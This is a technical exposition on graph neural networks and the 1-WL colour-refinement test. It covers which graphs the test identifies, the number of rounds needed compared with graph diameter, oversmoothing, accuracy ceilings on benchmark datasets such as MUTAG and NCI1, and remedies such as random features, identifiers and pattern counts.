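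The check gives the following results for the carbon skeletons of some molecules, ignoring hydrogens and bond types. Toluene, para-xylene and mesitylene are benzene rings with one, two and three extra carbons attached. The extra carbons are at opposite corners of the ring in para-xylene and at every other corner in mesitylene.

| Skeleton | After step 2 | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of four (cyclobutane) | two separate edges | yes |
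| Ring of five (cyclopentane) | unchanged, a bouquet | yes |
| Ring of six (benzene) | unchanged | no |
| Toluene | two separate edges and three single nodes | yes |
| Para-xylene | unchanged, with its ring of six | no |
| Mesitylene | three separate paths of three nodes | yes |
| Decalin | a ring of ten | no |
| Bicyclopentyl | two rings of five, each with three colours | no |

In mesitylene, ring carbons with an attachment alternate with ring carbons without one. There are three of each kind, and each carbon is adjacent to two of the other kind, so six of the nine possible edges between the kinds are present. Step 2 replaces these six edges with the three missing ones, and the ring disappears. In para-xylene, exactly half of the possible edges between the two kinds of ring carbon are present, so step 2 keeps them. The test confuses para-xylene's skeleton with two separate triangles that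 each have one extra carbon. In bicyclopentyl, the five-rings that remain are not bouquets, because the carbons in a bouquet's ring all have the same colour.

Arvind and colleagues avoid building the complement by drawing a graph whose nodes are the colour classes, with an edge between two classes if some but not all possible edges run between them. Each component of this graph must be a tree in which class sizes never decrease along paths leading away from a smallest class. At most one class per component may have some but not all of its possible inner edges, and that class must be one of the smallest. Decalin fails because class C has some but not all of its possible inner edges and contains four nodes, while class A has only two. If a graph passes, one can build an isomorphism to any graph with the same colour counts by matching a smallest class first and following the stars outwards.

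Both versions take $O((n+m)\log n)$ steps, the same as computing the colouring. The remaining work is linear.

Kiefer and colleagues draw two consequences for networks. First, in a graph that the test identifies, two nodes share a stable colour only if a symmetry maps one to the other, so a network can separate any two nodes that no symmetry relates. The converse fails for a graph made of two separate triangles, where a symmetry maps any node to any other but the test does not identify the graph. Second, if the test identifies a graph, it still does so after we add any node features.

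### Almost every graph passes

*Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) proves that a very simple colouring method tells all the nodes apart in almost all graphs, meaning that the share of exceptions among the $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ graphs on $n$ labelled nodes tends to zero as $n$ grows. Picking one of these graphs uniformly at random is the same as flipping a fair coin for each possible edge.

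The proof uses the nodes of highest degree as landmarks. In almost all graphs, the largest $n^{0.15}$ degrees are all different, so round 1 gives each of these nodes a colour of its own. In round 2, the colour of every other node records which landmarks that node is adjacent to. Two nodes agree on $k$ landmarks with probability about $2^{-k}$, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so separating them all takes somewhat more than $2\log_2 n$ landmarks.

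With $n^{0.15}$ landmarks, this argument works only for graphs with at least roughly ten trillion nodes. The test does far better in practice, because round 2 records the degrees of all neighbours, not just those of the landmarks. In the comparison by Balcilar and colleagues, the test failed to distinguish about one pair in 200,000 even among connected graphs with eight nodes.

According to *Logical complexity of graphs*, two rounds give every node in a random graph on $n$ nodes its own colour with probability above $1 - n^{-1/7}$, once $n$ is large enough. Babai and Kučera showed that with three rounds, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in $n$.

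Once all colours differ, one more round identifies the graph, because each node's new colour then determines exactly which nodes are its neighbours. Two rounds are usually not enough. A large random graph contains four nodes w, x, y, z of equal degree such that wx and yz are edges and xy and zw are not. Replacing wx and yz with xy and zw leaves the degrees of every node's neighbours unchanged, so the colours after round 2 stay the same, but the new graph is typically not isomorphic to the old one.

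### Regular graphs and real data

The theorem can hold even if the test fails on every regular graph, because regular graphs are extremely rare. For example, about one in $10^{33}$ graphs with 20 nodes is cubic.

For the same reason, we can infer little about real data from the theorem. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes, a typical node has about 500 neighbours, whereas a carbon atom has at most four. Whether the test identifies a sparse random graph depends on the average degree. Verbitsky and Zhukovskii report that if the average degree stays somewhat above the natural logarithm of $n$, about 7 for 1,000 nodes, every node still gets its own colour with probability tending to 1. If it stays constant while $n$ grows, the test identifies the graph with a probability that tends to neither 0 nor 1. The failures come from small separate components with exactly one cycle, such as an isolated ring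 of six nodes.

Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024), in *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, ask instead how fragile the failures are. They take any graph, including a regular one, and add or remove the edge between each pair of nodes with a probability slightly above $\ln n / n$. With probability tending to 1, colour refinement then gives every node its own colour. They call the change tiny, which is true for dense graphs, but on 1,000 nodes it alters about 3,500 pairs, while a cubic graph of that size has only 1,500 edges. A much smaller change would not work for every graph. If a graph consists of many separate cubic pieces with at most ten nodes each, it would leave many pieces untouched, and refinement cannot tell their nodes apart.

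Node features are a more realistic solution. In *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs*, Isaev, Makai and colleagues (2026) study random regular graphs whose degree is at least some large constant and at most $n/2$. With probability tending to 1, refinement separates all nodes within twice the diameter plus three rounds for every starting colouring with at least two colours, so marking a single node is enough.

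Isaev and colleagues expect the result to hold from degree 3 upwards, but their method does not cover degree 3, the case that matters for carbon cages. Replacing one carbon atom in a cage with nitrogen would add a second colour, but no theorem here guarantees that refinement would then separate all the atoms of a particular cage.

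## Choosing the depth: rounds needed compared with the diameter

In general, the diameter and the number of rounds until the colouring is stable are separate quantities, and both matter when choosing the depth. The diameter is the number of layers after which every node can have received information from every other node. Isaev and colleagues tie the number of rounds to the diameter, but only for random regular graphs of large degree with at least two starting colours.

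The number of rounds the colouring needs to become stable can be smaller or larger than the diameter. If every node of a path has its own feature, the colouring is stable from the start, but a feature at one end still needs as many layers as the path has edges to reach the other end. In some graphs, including one with twelve nodes, the colouring needs more rounds than the diameter.

### Twelve nodes, diameter 3, eleven rounds

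Kiefer and McKay list a graph in which node 0 has degree 1 and the other eleven nodes have degree 5:

| Node | Neighbours | Node | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 11 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 | 8 | 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 9 | 4, 6, 7, 10, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 9, 11 | 10 | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 11 | 11 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |

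Node 0 is one step from node 1, two steps from nodes 2 to 5 and three steps from the rest. Any two of the nodes 1 to 11 are at most two steps apart, so the diameter is 3. All nodes start with the same colour, and the test then runs as follows:

| Round | Class that splits | Parts | Reason | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all nodes | 0 and 1–11 | node 0 has degree 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1–11 | 1 and 2–11 | 1 is next to 0 | 3 |
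| 3 | 2–11 | 2–5 and 6–11 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 are next to 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6–11 | 6–9 and 10, 11 | 10 and 11 have two neighbours among 2–5, the others have one | 5 |
| 5 | 6–9 | 6, 7 and 8, 9 | 8 and 9 are next to both 10 and 11, while 6 and 7 are next to one of them | 6 |
| 6 | 2–5 | 2, 3 and 4, 5 | 4 and 5 have a neighbour among 8 and 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 10, 11 | 10 and 11 | 10 is next to 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 6, 7 | 6 and 7 | 7 is next to 10 | 9 |
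| 9 | 2, 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 is next to 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 4, 5 | 4 and 5 | 5 is next to 2 | 11 |
| 11 | 8, 9 | 8 and 9 | 8 is next to 5 | 12 |

An anonymous network with three layers, equal to the graph's diameter, can sort the twelve nodes into only four classes. A fourth layer can separate a fifth class, and the network needs eleven layers to give every node its own vector. With ten layers or fewer, nodes 8 and 9 have equal vectors whatever the network's weights.

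After three layers, the vector of node 8 already depends on all twelve nodes. But the unfolding from node 8 contains these nodes as unnamed copies, and a network can't distinguish two copies of the same node from copies of two different nodes. The only difference between the neighbours of 8 and those of 9 is that 8 is next to 5 and 9 is next to 4. This difference has no effect until 4 and 5 have different colours, which depends on 2 and 3 having different colours, which depends on 6 and 7, which in turn depends on 10 and 11.

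### The whole graph needs seven rounds

A readout over all nodes can recognise this graph before the colouring is stable. After round 6, the nodes other than 0 and 1 form the pairs {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9} and {10, 11}. If another graph has the same colour counts after round 7, its nodes have the same numbers of neighbours in each of these classes as the nodes of the same colour in this graph.

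This fixes every edge except in four places, where each node of one pair has exactly one neighbour in another pair. These places link the pairs in the chain {10, 11}, {6, 7}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {8, 9}. We can give the name 10 to the node next to both members of {2, 3}, then name the other nodes by following the chain. This naming is an isomorphism, so seven rounds identify the graph.

Six rounds are too few to distinguish this graph from the one obtained by replacing edges 2–3 and 4–5 with 2–4 and 3–5. Nodes 2 to 5 share a colour through round 5, so the swap changes no colour through round 6. Round 7 distinguishes the graphs because node 2 has a neighbour in the colour class {2, 3} in the original graph but not in the new one. Both graphs have diameter 3, yet every anonymous network with at most six layers gives them the same output.

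### Graphs that need n − 1 rounds

On a graph with n nodes, at most n − 1 rounds of 1-WL can split a colour class. A graph that needs all n − 1 rounds gains exactly one class in each round and ends with a different colour at every node. Its nodes must have exactly two different degrees, because round 1 groups nodes by degree and has to produce two classes.

Such graphs are rare. Kiefer and McKay report that none exists with two to nine nodes. Their exhaustive computer search found 16 with ten nodes, out of about 12 million graphs of that size, and 32 with twelve. It was unclear from these examples whether larger ones exist.

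Kiefer and McKay then searched graphs with degrees 2 and 3 up to 64 nodes, found a common pattern and extended it to infinite families. Graphs with n nodes that need n − 1 rounds exist for n = 12 and for every n from 10 upwards, unless n leaves a remainder of 6 or 12 when divided by 18. For the remaining sizes from 10 upwards, such as 24 and 30, some graph needs at least n − 2 rounds.

Kiefer and de Mel later proved that these families contain all the graphs with degrees 2 and 3 that need n − 1 rounds. Any graph of a missing size that needs n − 1 rounds must therefore have a different set of degrees, and whether any such graph exists is an open question.

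The families with an even number of nodes behave much like the twelve-node graph. For n = 1,000, the first 499 rounds sort the nodes into 500 pairs, and each of the next 500 rounds splits one pair. After ten rounds there are only eleven classes. A large random graph almost always needs only two rounds.

### Diameter 2 does not help

A graph with many nodes, all of degree 2 or 3, can't have a very small diameter, but its complement can. Taking the complement loses no information about colours, so each round splits the nodes of both graphs in the same way, and both need the same number of rounds.

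To find the complement's diameter, take two nodes u and v that are not neighbours in the complement. They are neighbours in the original graph, where each has at most two other neighbours. Of the remaining n − 2 nodes, at least

$$(n-2) - 2 - 2 = n - 6$$

are therefore next to neither u nor v in the original. In the complement, all of these are next to both. For n of 7 or more there is at least one such node, so u and v are two steps apart. The complement has diameter 2.

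For n = 1,000, this gives a graph of diameter 2 with degrees 996 and 997 that needs 999 rounds. By the same counting, the complement of the twelve-node graph also has diameter 2, since two adjacent nodes of degree 5 in the original graph are together adjacent to at most eight of the other ten nodes. This complement needs eleven rounds.

Diameter 2 is the smallest diameter at which the test can tell any nodes apart, because in a graph of diameter 1 every node is adjacent to every other and all nodes keep the same colour. The diameter gives no useful upper limit on the number of rounds.

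### Comparing nodes and graphs

The number of rounds needed also depends on whether the two nodes being compared are in the same graph. Krebs and Verbitsky credit Norris (1995) with proving that if two nodes of an n-node graph have equal colours after n − 1 rounds, their colours stay equal in every later round. Telling apart nodes in two different graphs can take almost twice as many rounds.

| Comparison, with n nodes per graph | Rounds that always suffice | Rounds that some cases need |
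|---|---|---|
| Two nodes of one graph | n − 1 | n − 1, for infinitely many n |
| Two nodes of different connected graphs | 2n − 1 | more than 2n − 16√n |
| Colour counts of two graphs | n | about n − 8√n |

The bound 2n − 1 follows from treating the two graphs as one graph with 2n nodes. Krebs and Verbitsky built two long chains of blocks to show that this bound is nearly exact. Each chain has a single node of degree 1 at one end, called u in the first graph and v in the second. The chains differ only in the block at the other end.

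The nodes of both chains fall into types, and, except for u and v, nodes of the same type have the same number of neighbours of each type. A difference between the chains can therefore show up only on a walk that ends at u or v. Telling u from v requires a walk that goes to the far end, where it continues in different directions in the two graphs, and then comes back.

With 1,066 nodes in each graph, the path there is 919 steps long. Nodes u and v have the same colour through round 1,838 and first differ in round 1,839, although each graph on its own reaches a stable colouring before round 1,066.

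Krebs and Verbitsky also describe a version with small diameter, which they get by adding one node to each graph and joining it to all nodes of certain types. Some pairs of nodes still take close to n rounds to tell apart.

For whole graphs, one round more than either graph needs on its own is enough, which gives the n in the last row. In October 2025, Kiefer and de Mel published a theorem that no two graphs with n ≥ 3 nodes are first told apart in round n − 1. If both graphs gain one class per round, each has only one pair of nodes still sharing a colour after round n − 2, and the remaining nodes already match one to one between the graphs. They show that the two pairs must then match as well, so the test never separates the graphs.

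The theorem is stated for all pairs of graphs, but its proof assumes that both graphs gain one class per round. The test can also separate two graphs one round after their own colourings have become stable, so a pair that becomes stable in round n − 2 would need a separate argument. Nobody has found a pair that needs more rounds than the construction of Krebs and Verbitsky, so the worst case for two graphs lies between about n − 8√n and n.

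### Numbered edges

Many results on anonymous processors assume that each node numbers its edges 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that each message carries the numbers its edge has at both ends. The diameter then matters again. Hendrickx (2014) proved in *Views in a Graph* that, under this assumption, a graph with n nodes and diameter D needs at most on the order of D + D log(n/D) rounds.

A counting argument shows why. After any number of rounds, compare the smallest class with the largest class D rounds later:

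1. Take any two nodes v and w, and write down a shortest route from v to w as a list of edge numbers, recording the number at which the route leaves each node and the number at which it enters the next.
2. Suppose v′ has the same colour as v after t + D rounds. A route with the same numbers then starts at v′, and its last node has the same colour as w after t rounds.
3. Two different starting nodes never lead to the same last node, because the entry numbers allow us to trace the route back.

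The class of v after t + D rounds is therefore no larger than the class of w after t rounds. This holds for every v and w, so the largest class after t + D rounds is no larger than the smallest class after t rounds.

As long as the colouring is not stable, the next round splits some class, and one of the parts has at most half of its nodes. After D more rounds, no class is larger than this part. The size of the largest class therefore halves at least every D + 1 rounds. At the start we can do better, because D rounds produce at least D + 1 classes, and the smallest of them has at most n/(D + 1) nodes. Altogether, the colouring is stable after at most

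$$2D + (D+1)\log_2\frac{n}{D+1}$$

rounds. For 1,000 nodes and diameter 2, this is 29 rounds, against the 999 that anonymous networks can need.

In the twelve-node graph, node 0 is the only node of its colour after round 1. With numbered edges, every node therefore has its own colour after round 4, however we number the edges. Without the numbers, a node can't follow one particular neighbour from round to round, so step 2 fails.

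The logarithm is necessary. *Distinguishing Views in Symmetric Networks* (Dereniowski, Kosowski and Pajak, 2014) constructs graphs with numbered edges that need more rounds as they grow, although their diameter stays at 3. The nodes form a grid with 2ˡ columns. Two nodes in the same row look alike to depth k if the last k binary digits of their column numbers match, because each step along an edge reduces the number of matching final digits by at most one. For l = 10 the graph has 12,288 nodes, and two nodes that the test eventually separates still look alike after nine rounds.

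Edge numbers are arbitrary, so the same graph can produce a different output when its edges are numbered differently. Anonymous networks avoid this by treating all neighbours alike.

### Depth with unique identifiers

If every node has a unique identifier, a node can collect the whole graph. In each layer it sends its neighbours all the nodes and edges it has recorded, and the identifiers let it recognise repeated records of the same node. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* concludes that a network can then compute any computable function of a connected graph if its depth is at least the diameter, its width is unlimited and its layers can carry out any computation.

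A network can need one more layer than the diameter. Suppose node v has one neighbour a, and a has two further neighbours b and c. The diameter is 2 whether or not b and c are joined by an edge. After two layers, v's state reflects that a is next to b and c, but information about whether b and c are joined reaches v only in the third layer. So a depth of diameter + 1 is safe.

This applies to networks that produce an output at every node. If nodes have unique identifiers and the readout is sufficiently powerful, one layer is enough. Each node outputs its own identifier and those of its neighbours, and the readout reconstructs the graph from these lists. An anonymous network can't do this because its lists don't identify the nodes.

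All of this assumes unlimited width, since narrow messages can force a depth far beyond the diameter.

### What extra layers cost

In principle, a network can always imitate a shallower one, for example by copying the node vectors unchanged through the extra layers. In practice, extra layers can make the vectors of different nodes more similar, an effect called oversmoothing.

The ring of six nodes is a small example. Start one node at 1 and the others at 0, and use GCN layers with weight 1. Since every node has degree 2, each layer replaces a node's value by the average of its own value and those of its two neighbours. After many layers every node is close to 1/6. The difference between the marked node and the node opposite it is

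$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^t$$

after t layers. Other weights change the average and the difference by the same factor, as long as each node holds a single positive number. A summing layer that gives a node and its neighbours equal weight also has this problem, because on this ring a sum is just three times the average.

A residual connection, which adds a node's old vector to the layer's output, slows the loss. The second row of the table shows the difference when we add the old value and halve the result to keep the average at 1/6.

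| Layers | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.33 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.000000001 |
| Averaging with residual connection | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.017 | 0.00007 |

Consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1/6 are about 0.000000015 apart, so after 50 layers without residual connections a computer may store the same number at all six nodes, even though the values differ in exact arithmetic. A trained network has longer vectors and can learn weights that counteract this, but training still has to find those weights. On Davidson and Dym's trees, outputs can become too similar to use after only three layers.

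The experiments in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* on detecting four-node rings also give a sense of how much depth helps a network with identifiers. The graphs had 8 to 44 nodes, with average diameters from 4 to 11. Loukas trained 240 networks with 5 to 20 layers and widths of 2, 10 or 20. All used GIN layers with residual connections, which had done better than every other design Loukas tried.

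Some small networks classified all test graphs correctly when the graphs had at most 16 nodes. On larger graphs no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest the best stayed below 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Distance can't explain the drop in accuracy, because a node with identifiers can detect a four-node cycle through itself after two layers, and even the shallowest networks had five layers.

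The product of depth and width predicted success better than depth did. For graph sizes where at least one network solved the task, almost every network whose product was at least the smallest successful value also solved it, whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. So once a network has enough layers to reach the relevant nodes, making it wider can work as well as making it deeper. This result comes from one task on specially built graphs and does not show how anonymous networks behave.

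### Setting the depth

These results lead to a procedure for a given set of graphs:

1. Work out how far information has to travel. If the correct answer at a node depends on features k steps away, the network needs at least k layers to get it right on new graphs, even if fewer layers separate all the nodes in the training data.
2. Run the 1-WL test on all the graphs together, starting from the features that the network will receive, and note the first round that splits no class. Layers beyond the last round that did split a class cannot separate anything more.
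3. Look for an earlier round that already separates everything with different correct answers. For outputs at nodes, compare colours. For outputs on whole graphs, compare colour counts, which can take fewer rounds, as with the seven and eleven rounds of the twelve-node graph.
4. Start from the larger of the numbers from steps 1 and 3, and train a few deeper networks as well. A layer with fixed weights and limited width may do less than a full round of the test, so a trained network can need more layers than the test needs rounds.
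5. When comparing depths, also try a wider network of similar cost, and let the readout use the vectors from every layer, as GIN does, so that later layers cannot erase what earlier ones found.

If the test needs many more rounds than the diameter, better starting features can save more layers than any change to the architecture. In the twelve-node graph, suppose node 8 starts with its own colour. Round 1 then produces four classes, round 2 produces eight, and round 3 gives every node its own colour. The test now needs three rounds, which equals the diameter, instead of eleven.

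A network that has to work for every graph with up to n nodes can't rely on such a count. For connected graphs with up to 30 nodes, 59 layers are enough to compare nodes across graphs, and 30 are enough to compare whole graphs. Trees need far fewer layers, since a depth equal to the radius is enough. The graphs that come close to the general limits are specially built, and for most data the count in step 2 will be much smaller.

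## Checking whether the limit matters for a dataset, and what to add when it does

The number of 1-WL rounds needed to tell two graphs apart determines how deep a network must be to do the same, but a network can't tell some graphs apart at any depth. This hurts accuracy on a dataset only if the dataset contains such graphs with different correct answers.

### From colours to a ceiling on accuracy

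The run of the 1-WL test that helps to set the depth also gives an upper limit on accuracy:

1. Give every node the features that the network will receive, and run the test on all the graphs together, for as many rounds as the network has layers. Add one round if the messages carry degrees, as in GCN.
2. Put graphs with the same colour counts into one group. An anonymous network of this depth has to give the same answer for the whole group.
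3. In each group, count the graphs that have the group's most common label. Add up these numbers and divide by the number of graphs. No such network can have a higher accuracy on this dataset.
4. Within groups that contain different labels, separate the graphs that are not isomorphic and repeat step 3. This gives the ceiling for any deterministic model that ignores the order of the nodes, however powerful it is. A more expressive architecture can gain at most the difference between the two ceilings.

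If the labels are numbers, predicting each group's mean instead of its most common label gives the lowest possible squared error, which replaces the accuracy ceiling. If the network has to label nodes, each group consists of the nodes that share a colour.

Here is an invented dataset of ten graphs without node features:

| Graph | Copies | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six | 3 | inactive, inactive, active |
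| Two triangles | 2 | active, active |
| Prism | 1 | inactive |
| K₃,₃ | 1 | inactive |
| Tree A | 1 | active |
| Tree B | 1 | inactive |
| Path of three nodes | 1 | inactive |

The test puts the rings and the pairs of triangles into one group, with three active graphs and two inactive ones, so a network can get at most three of these five right. It also puts the prism and K₃,₃ into one group, but they have the same label, so a network can get both right. After two rounds, each of the other three graphs is in a group of its own. A network can therefore get at most 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of the 10 graphs right.

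With a single layer, the best possible score is 7 out of 10, because trees A and B differ only from round 2 onwards. A model that separated all non-isomorphic graphs would get at most 9 out of 10, because one of the three identical rings has a different label from the other two.

### The standard datasets are nearly free of confused graphs

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran this check on eleven datasets that researchers had used to test more expressive networks. Zopf counted how many of the graphs with no isomorphic copy in their dataset the 1-WL test separates from every other graph there. This is weaker than identifying a graph among all graphs. The table gives percentages for eight of the datasets, using node features where a dataset has them.

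| Dataset | Separated, 1 round | Separated, 3 rounds | Ceiling from node count alone | Ceiling, 1 round | Ceiling, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 32.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 | 95.7 | 100 |
| NCI1 | 94.2 | 100 | 63.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| NCI109 | 94.9 | 100 | 63.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| PROTEINS | 100 | 100 | 73.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| ENZYMES | 100 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 | 100 |
| COLLAB | 100 | 100 | 60.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
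| IMDB-BINARY | 100 | 100 | 60.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

On the other three, DD and the two Reddit datasets, one round separates every graph and the ceiling is 100%. MUTAG still has six confused graphs after three rounds, but each has the same label as the graphs it is confused with, so they don't lower the ceiling. Removing the node features lowers the three-round ceiling only slightly, to 96.8% on MUTAG and 99.4% on NCI1.

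The accuracy ceilings on the two IMDB datasets are low because some identical graphs have different labels, so a more expressive network would have the same ceilings. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) found that the 1,000 graphs in IMDB-BINARY include only 537 different graphs, and the 1,500 in IMDB-MULTI only 387. One round of the 1-WL test separates all the different graphs. Subramonian and colleagues audited nine benchmarks, including three citation networks with labels on the nodes. In all nine, the ceiling for a network limited by the test equalled the ceiling for one that can separate any non-isomorphic inputs.

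Trained networks score well below these ceilings. In the 2018 comparison by Xu and colleagues, GIN scored 82.7% on NCI1 and 75.1% on IMDB-BINARY, so most of its errors must have other causes.

Zopf also measured how closely one-layer networks can fit the datasets. An ordinary neural network given the colour counts came within 0.1 points of the one-round ceiling on ten of the eleven datasets. GIN reached only 76.2% on COLLAB. An attention network reached 51.0% on IMDB-BINARY, which is close to guessing, as one would expect of weighted averages when all nodes start out alike. GIN scored 100% on MUTAG, above the one-round ceiling of 95.7%. A single layer with the same inputs cannot exceed that ceiling, so the network probably received extra information, such as bond types.

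A high ceiling is weak evidence that a task is easy to learn, because the ceiling is the accuracy of a lookup table that already contains every label. It can also be high without any information about the edges. On MUTAG, grouping the molecules by number of atoms alone gives a ceiling of 86.2%, because molecules of the same size mostly share a label.

### Where the ceiling binds

Unlike these datasets, BREC, a benchmark that Flora and colleagues used in June 2026, was built to contain confusable graphs. It consists of 400 pairs of graphs that the 1-WL test cannot tell apart, so an anonymous network cannot separate any of them. Fifty of the pairs are ordinary regular graphs, and the oblivious 3-WL test also fails on 130 of the 400.

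Flora and colleagues labelled the edges with distances computed from the whole graph, such as the effective resistance. This is the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor, and it is 5/6 for neighbours in the ring of six and 2/3 for neighbours in a triangle. With such labels, a single layer separates most of the BREC pairs that only the 1-WL test fails to separate.

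Ring counting in molecules is the clearest practical case where the limit matters. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* reports that the limit hurts prediction of molecular properties that depend on ring counts, whereas a lack of data or oversmoothing holds back many node-level tasks. If the label is whether a molecule contains a six-ring, an anonymous network gives decalin and bicyclopentyl the same output, so it gets exactly one of them right.

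The check can miss this problem. If every molecule in a dataset has different colour counts from the others, the ceiling is 100% even when the label is the number of six-rings. A network can then memorise the labels, but it may fail on new molecules because no anonymous network can count six-rings in all molecules.

One way to look for such cases is to swap edges between nodes of equal colour, which leaves the colour counts unchanged, and check whether the correct label changes. For example, turning bicyclopentyl into decalin in this way raises the number of six-rings from zero to two. This only works if someone can determine the new graph's label.

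### The dispute over the yardstick

Researchers disagree about whether the 1-WL test and its higher-order versions are a good way to judge an architecture. The argument in favour is that if 1-WL cannot tell two graphs apart, no anonymous message-passing network can, whatever its weights and training data. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, add that message passing is a natural framework for studying discrete structure because it connects networks to graph isomorphism and logic. Zopf treats expressive power as necessary for good predictions but not sufficient.

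Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025), in *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, argue that the focus on expressivity is misguided because real tasks rarely need more than the 1-WL test, expressivity gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the theory assumes idealised networks. They propose a continuous measure, message passing complexity, of how hard it is to pass the information a task needs through a graph. On basic graph tasks, its predictions correlated strongly with the performance of trained networks.

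A yes-or-no answer also doesn't measure how similar two graphs are. Removing one edge from a ring of 1,000 nodes gives a path, and after three rounds 994 of the path's nodes still have the same colour as the nodes in the ring. The result is that the graphs differ, the same as for a ring and a complete graph.

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, of whom 10 said that expressive power should include giving similar graphs similar vectors and 8 said it should not. For counting small patterns, however, Subramonian and colleagues accept the tests as a valid measure.

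The tree mover's distance is an alternative that measures similarity. It compares the unfoldings of all the nodes in two graphs and adds up the cost of turning one collection of trees into the other. For the ring and the path, only six trees per thousand need changing at depth 3. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, use the bound

$$\lVert h(G) - h(H) \rVert \le L \cdot \mathrm{TMD}^{T+1}(G, H),$$

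where $h$ is a network with $T$ layers, TMD is the distance between unfoldings of the given depth, and $L$ depends on the network's weights. Graphs that are close in this distance therefore get similar outputs, unless the weights are large. The distance between the ring of six and the two triangles is zero, since their unfoldings are identical. Maskey and colleagues define finer versions for more expressive networks, for example by first adding triangle counts to the nodes.

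The bound matters for learning because a network can apply what it learned to a new graph only if it treats that graph like one from the training data. Maskey and colleagues show that the error on new graphs depends on the network's size and weights and on how far the test graphs are from the training graphs. Extra expressive power can increase both that distance and the network's size and weights.

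In an experiment on artificial graphs whose labels depend on the number of cycles, a message-passing network that received cycle counts as features did best of the models tested, while the most expressive models overfitted. A second experiment replaced more and more of the labels in three real datasets with random ones. The training loss still fell to zero, but the test error rose sharply, so fitting the training graphs is little evidence that a model will predict well on new ones.

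*Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that extra expressive power helps only if it leads to larger margins, meaning a wider gap between the classes.

The evidence supports using the test to rule architectures out, because a low accuracy ceiling proves that a network will fail. It doesn't support using the test to rank them, because a network with a high ceiling may still learn poorly. On NCI1, the ceiling for plain message passing is already 99.8%, so if a more expressive network does better there, its ability to separate more graphs can explain almost none of the gain.

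### Adding features, random numbers or identifiers

If the limit matters for a dataset, the simplest remedy is to add informative node features, because they leave the network's invariance intact. Suppose the six-ring and the pair of triangles each contain one nitrogen atom and five carbons. Round 1 does not separate the graphs, because each has one nitrogen, two carbons next to it and three other carbons. Round 2 separates them, because the two carbons next to the nitrogen are neighbours of each other in the triangle but not in the ring.

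On NCI1, atom types raise the one-round ceiling from 85.2% to 99.5%. But someone has to measure the features, and they don't help separate two graphs if they are the same in both. For example, decaprismane and dodecahedrane both contain only carbon and hydrogen, in arrangements the test can't distinguish.

Random features give each node a random number, drawn anew every time the network receives the graph. If all the numbers are different, two layers can separate the ring from the triangles, because a node's two neighbours pass on each other's numbers in a triangle but not in the ring. The network is then no longer exactly invariant. It may give different outputs for the same graph on different runs, and only the average over all draws is the same for isomorphic graphs.

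In *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features*, Egressy and Wattenhofer (2022) describe choosing node labels as a balance between giving the same graph the same labels and giving different graphs different labels. They adjust the balance through the number of random bits per node. With 10 bits, six nodes all get different labels with probability 98.5%. Giving 1,000 nodes different labels with probability 99.9% takes about 29 bits per node.

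Unique identifiers, such as each node's position in the input, let a sufficiently deep and wide network separate every pair of graphs, but the network then needs more training data. Numbering the nodes of a six-ring can give 60 different edge lists, and the network has to learn that they all represent the same graph. Two triangles have 10 possible edge lists, and a graph with 20 nodes and no symmetry has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022) warn in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* that such networks may need an unreasonably large sample or generalise poorly. In Loukas's four-cycle experiment, for example, a network with fresh identifiers fitted the training graphs but failed on new ones.

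Egressy and Wattenhofer avoid the many numberings by computing a canonical one, which is the same for isomorphic graphs. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time for all graphs, but the program NAUTY is fast in practice. Canonical numbering preserves exact invariance, but adding a single edge can change the whole numbering, so similar graphs may get very different inputs.

They also propose giving each node coordinates. They imagine a spring between every two nodes, with a natural length equal to the distance between the nodes in the graph, and take the coordinates from where the nodes settle. The coordinates vary from run to run, but the relative positions carry information about the graph.

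To compare these options, they trained five-layer GINs to mark the nodes of regular graphs that lie on a cycle or clique of a given size, a task plain networks cannot solve. Coordinates did significantly better than random features and canonical numbers, and needed less training data. Computing the coordinates requires the distances between all pairs of nodes, which takes on the order of $nm$ steps for $n$ nodes and $m$ edges.

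### Counting patterns in advance

Another option is to count, for each node, the small patterns that contain it, and add these counts to its features. Each node of the two triangles is in one triangle and each node of the six-ring is in none, so their features differ before the first layer. The same count separates the prism from K₃,₃. Decalin and bicyclopentyl need larger patterns. Neither molecule has a ring shorter than five, so the counts of all patterns with up to four nodes follow from the colours. Counting five-rings separates the two, because only bicyclopentyl has any.

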